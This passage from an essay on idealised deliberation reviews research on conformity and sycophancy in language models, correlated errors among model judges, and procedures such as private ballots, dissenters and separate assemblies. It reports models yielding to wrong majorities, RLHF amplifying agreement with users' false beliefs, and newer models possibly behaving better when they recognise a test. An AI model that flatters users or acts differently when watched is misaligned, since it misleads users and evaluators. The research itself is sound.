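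Merely mentioning an evaluation in a prompt apparently changes a model's behaviour, even if the evaluation has no consequences for the model. An experiment that describes a group, a discussion and a judge therefore does not fully remove social stakes. Hu and Qu came closer to doing so by removing the speakers, and their models still followed a wrong answer when it was simply repeated.

### Imitation or reward?

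Language models learn from text by people who had social stakes, such as jobs and friends, so the models' conformity could be a copy of ours. In the same way, a recording of a frightened man's voice trembles because he was afraid, even though the tape recorder feels no fear. If the models' conformity is a copy, the first two premises could both be true even if people conform only because of social stakes.

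Another possible cause is the training that comes after a model has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers train this base model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer, usually using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the latter. If people prefer answers that agree with them, RLHF could make a model more likely to agree, much as a wish for approval does in people.

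Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with their fully trained versions in four families, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. For each pair, they used only questions that both versions could answer confidently without pressure. They presented the other models' wrong answer in three ways, which gave 12 comparisons. In 10 of these, the base model yielded at least as often as the trained version. Both exceptions were in Mistral, where the base model still yielded on 58 and 96 per cent of questions. When the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier replies, Qwen's base model yielded on 92 per cent of questions and its trained version on 38 per cent.

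So conformity does not require RLHF, and later training often reduces it. But a base model is trained to continue text, not to answer correctly. If three speakers in a document answer A and a line says they all agree, the next answer is quite likely to be A, even if A is wrong. A base model that writes A may be predicting the document well, and it could have learned to do this from any repetitive text, not only from people who were afraid to disagree.

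Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for where in Llama the peers' messages take effect. This model processes text in 32 successive steps, called layers. Using a method called activation patching, they ran the model once on the question alone and once with the peers' messages added. They then copied the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second, let the second run continue, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned.

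Copying the state at layer 10 or 12 made no difference, because later layers still had access to the peers' messages. Copying it restored about 38 per cent of the lost probability at layer 14, 87 per cent at layer 16 and 97 per cent from layer 18 onwards. The messages therefore have most of their effect between layers 14 and 18. In Llama's base model, the wrong answer overtakes the right one at about the same depth as in the trained version. This is consistent with the effect having a common origin in both versions, but patching cannot show which stage of training produced it.

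On 50 of the questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo also reset some of the model's internal features to their values without the messages. Restoring the features that the messages had weakened reduced the probability of the wrong answer by about 16 percentage points, while resetting those that the messages had strengthened reduced it by only 2. They conclude that peer pressure mainly suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning and does not switch on a special mechanism for agreeing. But even resetting both kinds of feature raised the probability of the right answer by less than 4 points, so much of the effect remains unexplained.

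Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how later training can still make a model more agreeable. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In an idealised version of this process, each answer's new probability is proportional to

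old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the training pursues reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects the user, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. If agreeing earns one more point of reward than correcting and β is 1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 65 per cent of the time. This process amplifies an existing tendency to agree, so a model that never agreed with false beliefs would still never do so.

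Shapira and his colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistaken view above correction. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less common on the rest.

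A model that had been through RLHF also agreed with users more often than its immediate predecessor. This need not conflict with Kumarappan and Mujoo's results, because they compared base models with finished models, and instruction training may have reduced conformity by more than RLHF increased it. Shapira and his colleagues also studied agreement with users rather than with other agents, and an agent may treat the two differently.

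Both causes weaken the step from the first two premises to the conclusion. If agents conform because they imitate people, their behaviour may still depend on the social stakes those people faced. If they conform because training rewarded agreement, they have acquired a substitute for the wish for approval, which persists even though they have no careers or friendships.

### Yielding when unsure

The argument would be stronger if agents yielded because they treated others' answers as evidence, since idealised deliberators would have the same reason to yield. Like Carol in the cascade model, such an agent would follow its peers when its own evidence was weaker than theirs and keep its answer when its evidence was stronger. Informational influence should therefore increase with the agent's uncertainty.

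Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this with seven models. They measured uncertainty by asking each model the same ten-option question up to 100 times and calculating the entropy of its answers,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of times it chose each option. *H* is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers equally between two options. They then gave the model four of the options, including the right one, and let it choose. Finally, they suggested a wrong option that had not been among the four and asked the model to make a final decision.

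| Questions | Seven models, switched when *H* = 0 | Seven models, switched when *H* > 0 | GPT-5.4, switched when *H* = 0 | GPT-5.4, switched when *H* > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Models generally switched more often when they were less consistent. The difference was largest on economics for Llama 3.3 70B, which switched 7 per cent of the time when it had always given the same answer (*H* = 0) and 77 per cent of the time when it had not. Guo and colleagues compare this extra switching to informational influence. They call switching at *H* = 0 pure sycophancy and compare it to normative influence.

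Neither comparison is secure. Even if a model gives the same answer 100 times, someone else's different answer could still be informative. Some of the switching at higher *H* may not be deference. A model that chose an option 30 times out of 100 on its own might well choose it again when somebody raises it. In a further test, models did switch more often when the suggestion was the wrong answer they had chosen most often themselves.

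The formula for RLHF also predicts more yielding under uncertainty, even without informational influence. If training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7, a model that would have agreed half the time now agrees 73 per cent of the time, but one that would have agreed 1 per cent of the time still agrees less than 3 per cent of the time. A tendency to agree that was learned in training would therefore show mostly on questions where the model was already undecided. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the test on base models, which Guo and colleagues did not do, and vary how reliable the person making the suggestion is. Guo and colleagues did find that models generally switched more often when the suggestion came from a senior doctor or economist, but this result fits both models treating suggestions as evidence and models deferring to rank.

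*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which all the frontier models tested conformed to answers from simulated participants. The models followed answers close to their own much more readily than distant ones, which hardly affected them. A rational agent would also need less evidence to accept an answer it already found plausible. But ten participants were often no more persuasive than five, and in many cases less so. That would make sense if the models treated all the participants as one source, though a rational agent would need a reason to think they were.

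The experiment suggests a way a long deliberation could go wrong. An assembly that would reject a distant answer outright might accept it through a series of small, plausible steps, each suggested by only a few members. But taking one sensible step at a time also leads people to good conclusions they would once have rejected, so the number of steps doesn't show whether the result is a distortion.

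### Would more capable agents yield less?

The idealised people Yudkowsky describes would know more and think faster than real people. No existing agent is idealised in this way, but researchers can compare weaker language models with stronger ones.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that larger models conform less to majorities but are still vulnerable to them at the limits of their competence. Shapira and his colleagues cite other experiments in which larger models were more sycophantic towards users. Perhaps greater ability helps a model both to judge its peers' answers and to work out what a user wants to hear.

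More capable models also followed the crowd less in Hashemi and colleagues' music experiment. But in Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall switching rate on only one of the four question sets, economics. On business questions it switched 20 per cent of the time, more often than four of the six open models, all of which are much less capable in general. Olmo 3.1 32B switched only 5 per cent of the time, although it gave inconsistent answers to most of those questions. The models came from different developers and differed in training as well as ability, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of ability.

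There is even less evidence about the effect of reasoning before answering. Kumarappan and Mujoo, like Guo and colleagues, made their models answer immediately. In Shao's replays of the card puzzle, peers' messages mattered much less in reasoning mode, but mainly because the agents agreed even without reading them. A better test would press the same wrong answer on one model with its reasoning switched on and off, using questions that are equally hard for it in both modes.

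Comparisons between model generations are also hard to interpret because newer models may recognise the experiments more often. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that older models, tested on a smaller set of studies, recognised the experiment 51 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for newer models on the full set. If a newer model resists a wrong majority, it may be more independent, or it may have recognised Asch's experiment and resisted because that is the admirable response. Researchers would need unfamiliar experiments to tell these explanations apart.

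Even if conformity declines with ability, an idealised assembly would probably also face harder questions, so its members might still rely heavily on one another.

### Modelled people, perfect reasoners and language models

The comparison with a tape recorder is a weaker objection if the members of an assembly are modelled people. Christiano's emulated person would also have learned how to behave in a world of employers and friends, and would bring those habits into a world without them. Language models that keep conforming after the stakes have gone illustrate that a habit can outlast its cause. But unlike the agents in these experiments, a person can notice over the years that nothing bad happens to people who disagree, and change accordingly.

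Details are less likely to carry over. For example, Asch's subjects made far fewer errors when they had an ally, but language models don't always respond this way. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that yielding fell from 76 to 5 per cent when one of the three other models argued for the right answer. However, *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites an experiment on multiple-choice questions in which a single correct ally made most models conform more. Where researchers have studied an effect in people, their studies are a better guide to modelled people than any experiment with language models.

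We can learn almost nothing about perfect reasoners from these experiments. A perfect reasoner would not find a nonsensical argument more convincing because it came from a tool. It would sometimes follow a mistaken majority, as Carol does in the cascade model, but we know this from a proof, not from Llama's behaviour. The conclusion that conformity can survive without social stakes is true of perfect reasoners, but the first two premises add no support for it. At most, theorists might notice a mechanism in an experiment with language models and then study it separately.

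The evidence is most useful when the deliberators are themselves language models, because nobody then has to infer anything about people. The origin of the conformity also stops mattering, since a bad verdict is still bad if the assembly reached it by imitating frightened people. The auditors' principles explicitly exempt research into how groups of machines behave. There is still a problem if agents recognise a test and behave better in it than they would in the assembly.

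Such evidence applies only to the models and software that researchers have tested. When three of four other models argued for a wrong answer, Llama gave in 13 per cent of the time if their arguments came in a user's message and 60 per cent of the time if they appeared as its own earlier replies. A programmer could therefore change an assembly's verdict, perhaps without realising it, by changing the format in which members receive messages. Designers would have to test the exact system they planned to use and retest it whenever they changed the model.

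An AI might also use language models to predict what real people would conclude, as the simulated citizens' assemblies did. If the simulated people conformed to one another, the AI would have to work out whether real people would do the same or whether the model had introduced the conformity. Removing conformity introduced by the model would make the prediction more accurate, but removing conformity that real people would also show would idealise them, and somebody would have to choose and defend that idealisation.

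## Procedures meant to keep judgements independent

Designers who idealise people's motives have to decide which motives to change. They can avoid part of that decision by leaving the people as they are and changing who hears what, and when. For example, a juror who writes down her verdict before the discussion can't have copied it from the foreman, however much she would like to please him. But members are assembled so that they can learn from one another, and keeping them apart usually gives up some of that learning.

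### Why a thousand copies count as five

Suppose that *n* members each estimate something, and that ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If one member's estimate has variance σ², the variance of the group's average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*.

Fully independent members would achieve the same variance with a smaller group, of size

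*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

This is the effective number of members. For 1,000 copies of one person with ρ = 0.2, it is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5.

| Correlation between errors | 10 members count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.2, even a million copies would count as about 5 independent ones. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise the limit to 10.

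The formula is exact for averages when every pair is equally correlated, but it is only a rough guide to majority votes. Measuring errors, which the formula requires, also means knowing the right answers. On the question about grief, an observer could measure how often members agree but not how much of that agreement comes from shared error.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched what most of 100 people had said. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the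 models were unanimous, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

Across three sets of questions, the corresponding figure for people was between 4.0 and 5.8. This comparison favoured people, because the majority view of other people defined the right answers. But adding models does not seem to close the gap. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that a panel of 32 models still supplied only about two effective votes on three similar tasks.

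### Members built on different models

One remedy for the blind spots that copies of a model may share is to build the panel from different models. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested a panel of 21 language-model judges and found that the correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. By the formula, those correlations limit a panel of any size to about 1.9 and 2.9 effective members respectively, so mixing families helps only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges counted as 3.5 effective members. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain which judges shared errors, although family did matter on one set of questions.

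Unlike these panels, which judged questions with accepted answers, *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested a mix of models on two policy questions, using a system called the AI Council: how child welfare services should balance keeping families together against protecting children, and what cities should do about unaffordable housing. In each run, three agents each argued for one policy over three rounds. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the policies. Each evaluator had instructions to judge from a particular outlook, such as caution or practicality, and none saw the others' rankings.

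In one version every agent ran on the same small model, Mistral 7B. In the other, each evaluator ran on a different model. Sela measured how concentrated the evaluators' first choices were, which amounts to

(*v* − 7/3) ÷ (7 − 7/3),

where *v* is the number of votes for the most popular policy. An even three-way split would score 0 and unanimity scores 100 per cent. Using different models cut concentration from 70.9 to 46.1 per cent on child welfare, and from 46.0 to 22.9 per cent on housing. Put in votes, the favourite's average share fell from about 5.6 of the seven to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing.

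Using seven models instead of one hardly affected the result on child welfare. A programme of intensive support for families won all 25 runs with one model and 32 of 35 with seven. The housing result changed much more. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs when every agent used Mistral 7B but only 12 of 35 with mixed models, while rent control went from no wins to 15.

Someone who ran only the first version would have concluded that people with very different outlooks agreed on public housing, when the agreement came mostly from using Mistral 7B for every evaluator. However, Sela tried only one single-model panel, and seven copies of another model might have spread their votes more widely. The agents who argued for the policies also ran on different models in the two versions, so the evaluators read different debates.

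Evaluators can also disagree more without representing their assigned outlooks better. Sela asked a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge how well each evaluator's reasons fitted its outlook. Both evaluators reasoned faithfully in only about half of the cases where their outlooks should have conflicted, so some of the added disagreement may have come from models representing their outlooks badly.

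Discussion can quickly destroy a mixed panel's variety. When Sela let evaluators read one another's criticisms and reconsider, they tended to switch to whichever policy nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had supported. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that conformity in their debates was stronger when agents' first answers were more varied. Designers who use different models should probably collect each model's judgement before discussion begins.

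### What everybody already knows

Members who judge independently can still all be wrong if each has only part of the evidence. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example with three people, seven points in favour of A and four equally good points in favour of B. All three people know the four points for B and one of the points for A. Each also knows two of the other six points for A, which the others don't know. Each member therefore knows three points for A and four for B, and prefers B, although their combined evidence clearly favours A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

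In a private vote, all three would choose B. Discussion could reveal the case for A, but points that everybody knows have more chances to come up. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any point she knows, a point known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a point known to one person. On average, the group would hear 2.6 points for B and 2.5 for A. Stasser and Titus expected a further bias, because people more easily recall points for the option they already favour and feel that they should defend it.

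In one experiment, groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and each of the others had four. In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In others, each member learned only two of the best candidate's good points but all four of his bad ones. Members of these groups could have recovered all the information by pooling what they knew, but the groups chose the candidate that most members had preferred at the start.

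Lu, Yuan and McLeod later combined 65 studies of this kind. *Consilience* (2026) reports their finding that groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

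Better memory and unlimited time would fix part of this, since members who mention everything they know will not favour familiar points. But they would still have to want to mention points against their own side, and to realise that others might not know what they know. This is easy to overlook when others lack an experience such as nursing a dying parent.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts the test for language models. In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate people. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out both routes and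 leave North Hill.

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups that had to pool their facts were right 30.1 per cent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, still well below the 60.4 per cent they achieved with full information. More capable models did not reliably do better, and versions of GPT-5 scored little higher than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

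Li, Naito and Shirado then switched to a short protocol for 18 of the tasks. Each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, it summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
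| Short protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent begins by revealing all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

This is the clearest case in which changing the procedure but not the members nearly solves the problem. The usual gain may be smaller, because these 18 tasks were unusually hard for ordinary discussion; across all 65 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 55 per cent of the time. The agents' facts were also single sentences, whereas nobody could fit everything she has learned in her life into an opening statement.

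### Writing first, removing names and briefing everyone

Recording private judgements before discussion is the simplest defence against cascades and conformity. Deutsch and Gerard's students copied far fewer errors after writing down their own answers, and in Choi and colleagues' experiments a vote on first answers was more accurate on average than debate. But on a hidden profile the first answers are nearly all wrong, and members who have committed to one may be slow to change it. When Sela's evaluators were asked to reread their own reasoning and look for inconsistencies, none changed a vote in ten test runs. It would be better for members to record their evidence as well as their verdicts, so that the others could learn something new before hearing which verdict was ahead.

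Anonymous contributions protect against status effects and the fear of disapproval. The Delphi method, developed for consulting experts, combines anonymity with repeated rounds of feedback. Anonymity alone offers little protection against informational influence. It reduced participants' errors only slightly in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, and Hu and Qu's language models followed a repeated sentence that had no speaker. Choi and colleagues found that anonymity does help when agents defer to an answer merely because it is labelled as a peer's.

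Anonymity can hide useful information, because names sometimes tell readers something relevant about a message. Without names, nobody can tell that a message about bereavement came from a nurse, or that six similar messages came from one person. A simulated assembly could reduce this problem by having a program replace each name with the facts that matter, such as the author's relevant experience and whether an earlier message came from the same source.

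Moderators and balanced briefings affect which arguments a group hears and who gets to speak. In the Deliberative Polls, groups with both mostly did not polarise, although nobody knows which feature was responsible. Among language models, the short protocol for hidden profiles does some of a moderator's work by requiring every agent to contribute a fact and question the favoured option. Flechtner's agents, however, gained little from detailed instructions about good deliberation. Telling agents to be open-minded may matter less than making them take specific steps.

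A briefing gives all members a common source, so any mistake in it raises the correlation between their errors. Its writers also have to decide what balance means. If there are ten good arguments for A and three for B, equal space makes B look stronger than it is, but dividing the space in proportion requires the writers to judge which arguments are good. They could reduce this problem by letting supporters of each side write their own part, though views with no organised supporters would then be left out.

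### A dissenter who means it

Asch's subjects made far fewer errors when one other person broke with the majority. An organiser could try to get the same benefit by telling a member to argue against whatever the rest seem to favour. The Catholic Church did this from 1587 until 1983 by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that people respond to someone playing devil's advocate as they do to someone who sincerely disagrees. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed compensation for an injured person by computer. The participants favoured a low sum. The experimenters scripted the messages each participant received, so that two of the other three members seemed to agree with the participant. The third seemed either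 to agree too, to sincerely want a high sum, or to argue for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate sent identical messages. People who faced the sincere dissenter went on to think about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The other participants either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was saying, or knew that she agreed with it. Participants offered more and better solutions to a management problem with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates, even the one known to believe what the experimenter had asked her to argue. Nemeth suggests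 that people engage less with someone playing a part because they cannot hope to change her mind.

Nemeth's experiments comparing sincere dissenters with devil's advocates measured people's thoughts and the solutions they suggested, not whether groups reached the right verdict. In another experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though with more ill feeling. A perfect reasoner would treat the two kinds of speaker much more alike than Nemeth's participants did, because an argument is equally good whoever delivers it, although a sincere speaker also provides evidence that somebody found it convincing.

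Instructing some agents to dissent has mixed effects on groups of language models. With one dissenter in a group of four, GPT-4.1's accuracy on three of the hidden profiles rose from 23 to 49 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to 31. Li, Naito and Shirado found no proportion of dissenters that suited all five models they tested. All of these dissenters were playing devil's advocate, so the results don't show what effect a sincere dissenter would have.

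A simulated assembly can supply sincere dissenters in a way that no human committee can. If 60 runs reached conclusion A and 40 reached B, the organisers could send a member of a B run to address an A run. She would believe in B, know the best arguments for it, and have no past relationship with her listeners that would make her want their approval. If every run reached A, the organisers would have no dissenter to send, even if all the members had made the same mistake.

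### Keeping groups apart

Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 that a group can share too much even when its members share only honest evidence. In his model, scientists choose between two treatments. Each scientist tries the treatment she thinks is better and sees the results of those she is connected to. Fully connected groups learn faster, but they more often abandon the better treatment permanently, because a few unlucky early results reach everyone and everyone stops testing it. In a sparser network, some scientists don't see those results and keep testing the treatment. Deliberators could similarly stop developing the case for B if they all heard a poor version of it on the first day. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in 2017 that the advantage of sparse networks disappears under many other settings of the model.

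Berger, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation*, modelled a different way of limiting communication. They simulated 169 agents, each with seven of 500 reasons for or against a claim. Whether the claim was true depended on the total weight of all 500. In the full assembly, agents took turns sharing a reason with everyone. In the representative version, they first talked in 13 separate cells. Each cell then produced one representative, who collected seven of the cell's strongest reasons, and the 13 representatives continued the discussion.

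Germany used a similar design in 1987 to consider a new telecommunications standard. Randomly chosen citizens heard from experts, talked in parallel groups without the experts, and passed recommendations to neutral organisers who deliberated further.

When the simulated agents remembered everything, the representatives did about 4 per cent better than the full assembly after five steps of discussion, but the full assembly did about 6 per cent better after 1,000 steps because no reasons had been left out of its discussion. When agents could hold only seven reasons and preferred to forget those that conflicted with their overall view, the representatives did better at every length of discussion. Cells and full assemblies both stopped exchanging reasons early, and bringing representatives together restarted the exchange.

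In this model, separate cells mainly compensate for limited time and memory, so members with plenty of both should sit in one large assembly. Carlsmith's ghosts, who have endless time but ordinary minds, might still do better in cells. The model leaves out status and the wish to agree, which are other grounds for keeping people apart. It also assumes that agents agree on how strong each reason is, but an assembly on grief would spend much of its time arguing about that.

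Organisers can go further and run separate assemblies, comparing their verdicts only at the end. This limits path dependence, because an unlucky start misleads one assembly instead of everyone. In the cascade model, where each member's private signal is right two times in three, 99 members speaking in one line reach the right verdict about 71 per cent of the time. If the same members, with the same signals, form nine separate lines of eleven and the majority of the nine verdicts decides, the group is right about 92 per cent of the time.

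A private ballot of all 99 would do even better here, but would fail completely on a hidden profile. Separate assemblies are a compromise, because members can pool what they know within each assembly, and an accident in one doesn't affect the others. But the effective-number formula also applies to assemblies. If a hundred assemblies are filled with copies of the same few people, and the correlation between the assemblies' errors is 0.2, they count as about five independent ones. Choosing different people for each assembly would do more to expose shared prejudices than adding more assemblies of the same people.

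### Who chooses the procedure?

These procedures are useful only if they sometimes change the verdict, so whoever chooses them has some control over it, even when acting in good faith. Sela gave more weight to evaluators whose reasons fitted their outlook better, which sounds fair to everyone. On housing, this changed the winning policy in 19 of 35 runs. The evaluators who gained the most weight tended to favour deregulation, because the models Sela had assigned to their outlooks happened to reason more coherently. A designer who assigned the models differently might have strengthened another side without noticing.

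People who disagree about the verdict can still agree that some procedures are worse than others. Suppose that an assembly is judging a question about grief, where Ann supports answer A and Bob supports answer B, and neither knows who will speak first. Both want the verdict to depend on what the members know. In the cascade model, speaking in turn discards nearly all of that knowledge, while recording everyone's judgement before anyone speaks keeps it. Ann and Bob can therefore both prefer to record judgements first without conceding anything about grief.

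This reply depends on what the parties know and want. If Ann learns that she will speak first, she may come to favour cascades. A community that thinks elders should speak first and others should follow would object to anonymity on principle, without making a mistake about evidence. The reply also rules out bad procedures but doesn't establish which is best. Ann and Bob might agree to collect private judgements and still disagree about whether a verdict needs a majority or unanimity, or whether to weight members by how well they reason.

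If several procedures remain, the organisers can use more than one. Sela recommends reporting results with and without the weights, because if they differ, the outcome depends on how well particular models reason. Ann and Bob could each nominate procedures they consider fair. If all the procedures lead to A, Bob can't blame the choice of procedure for his defeat. If some lead to A and others to B, an AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule for spread would leave the question open.
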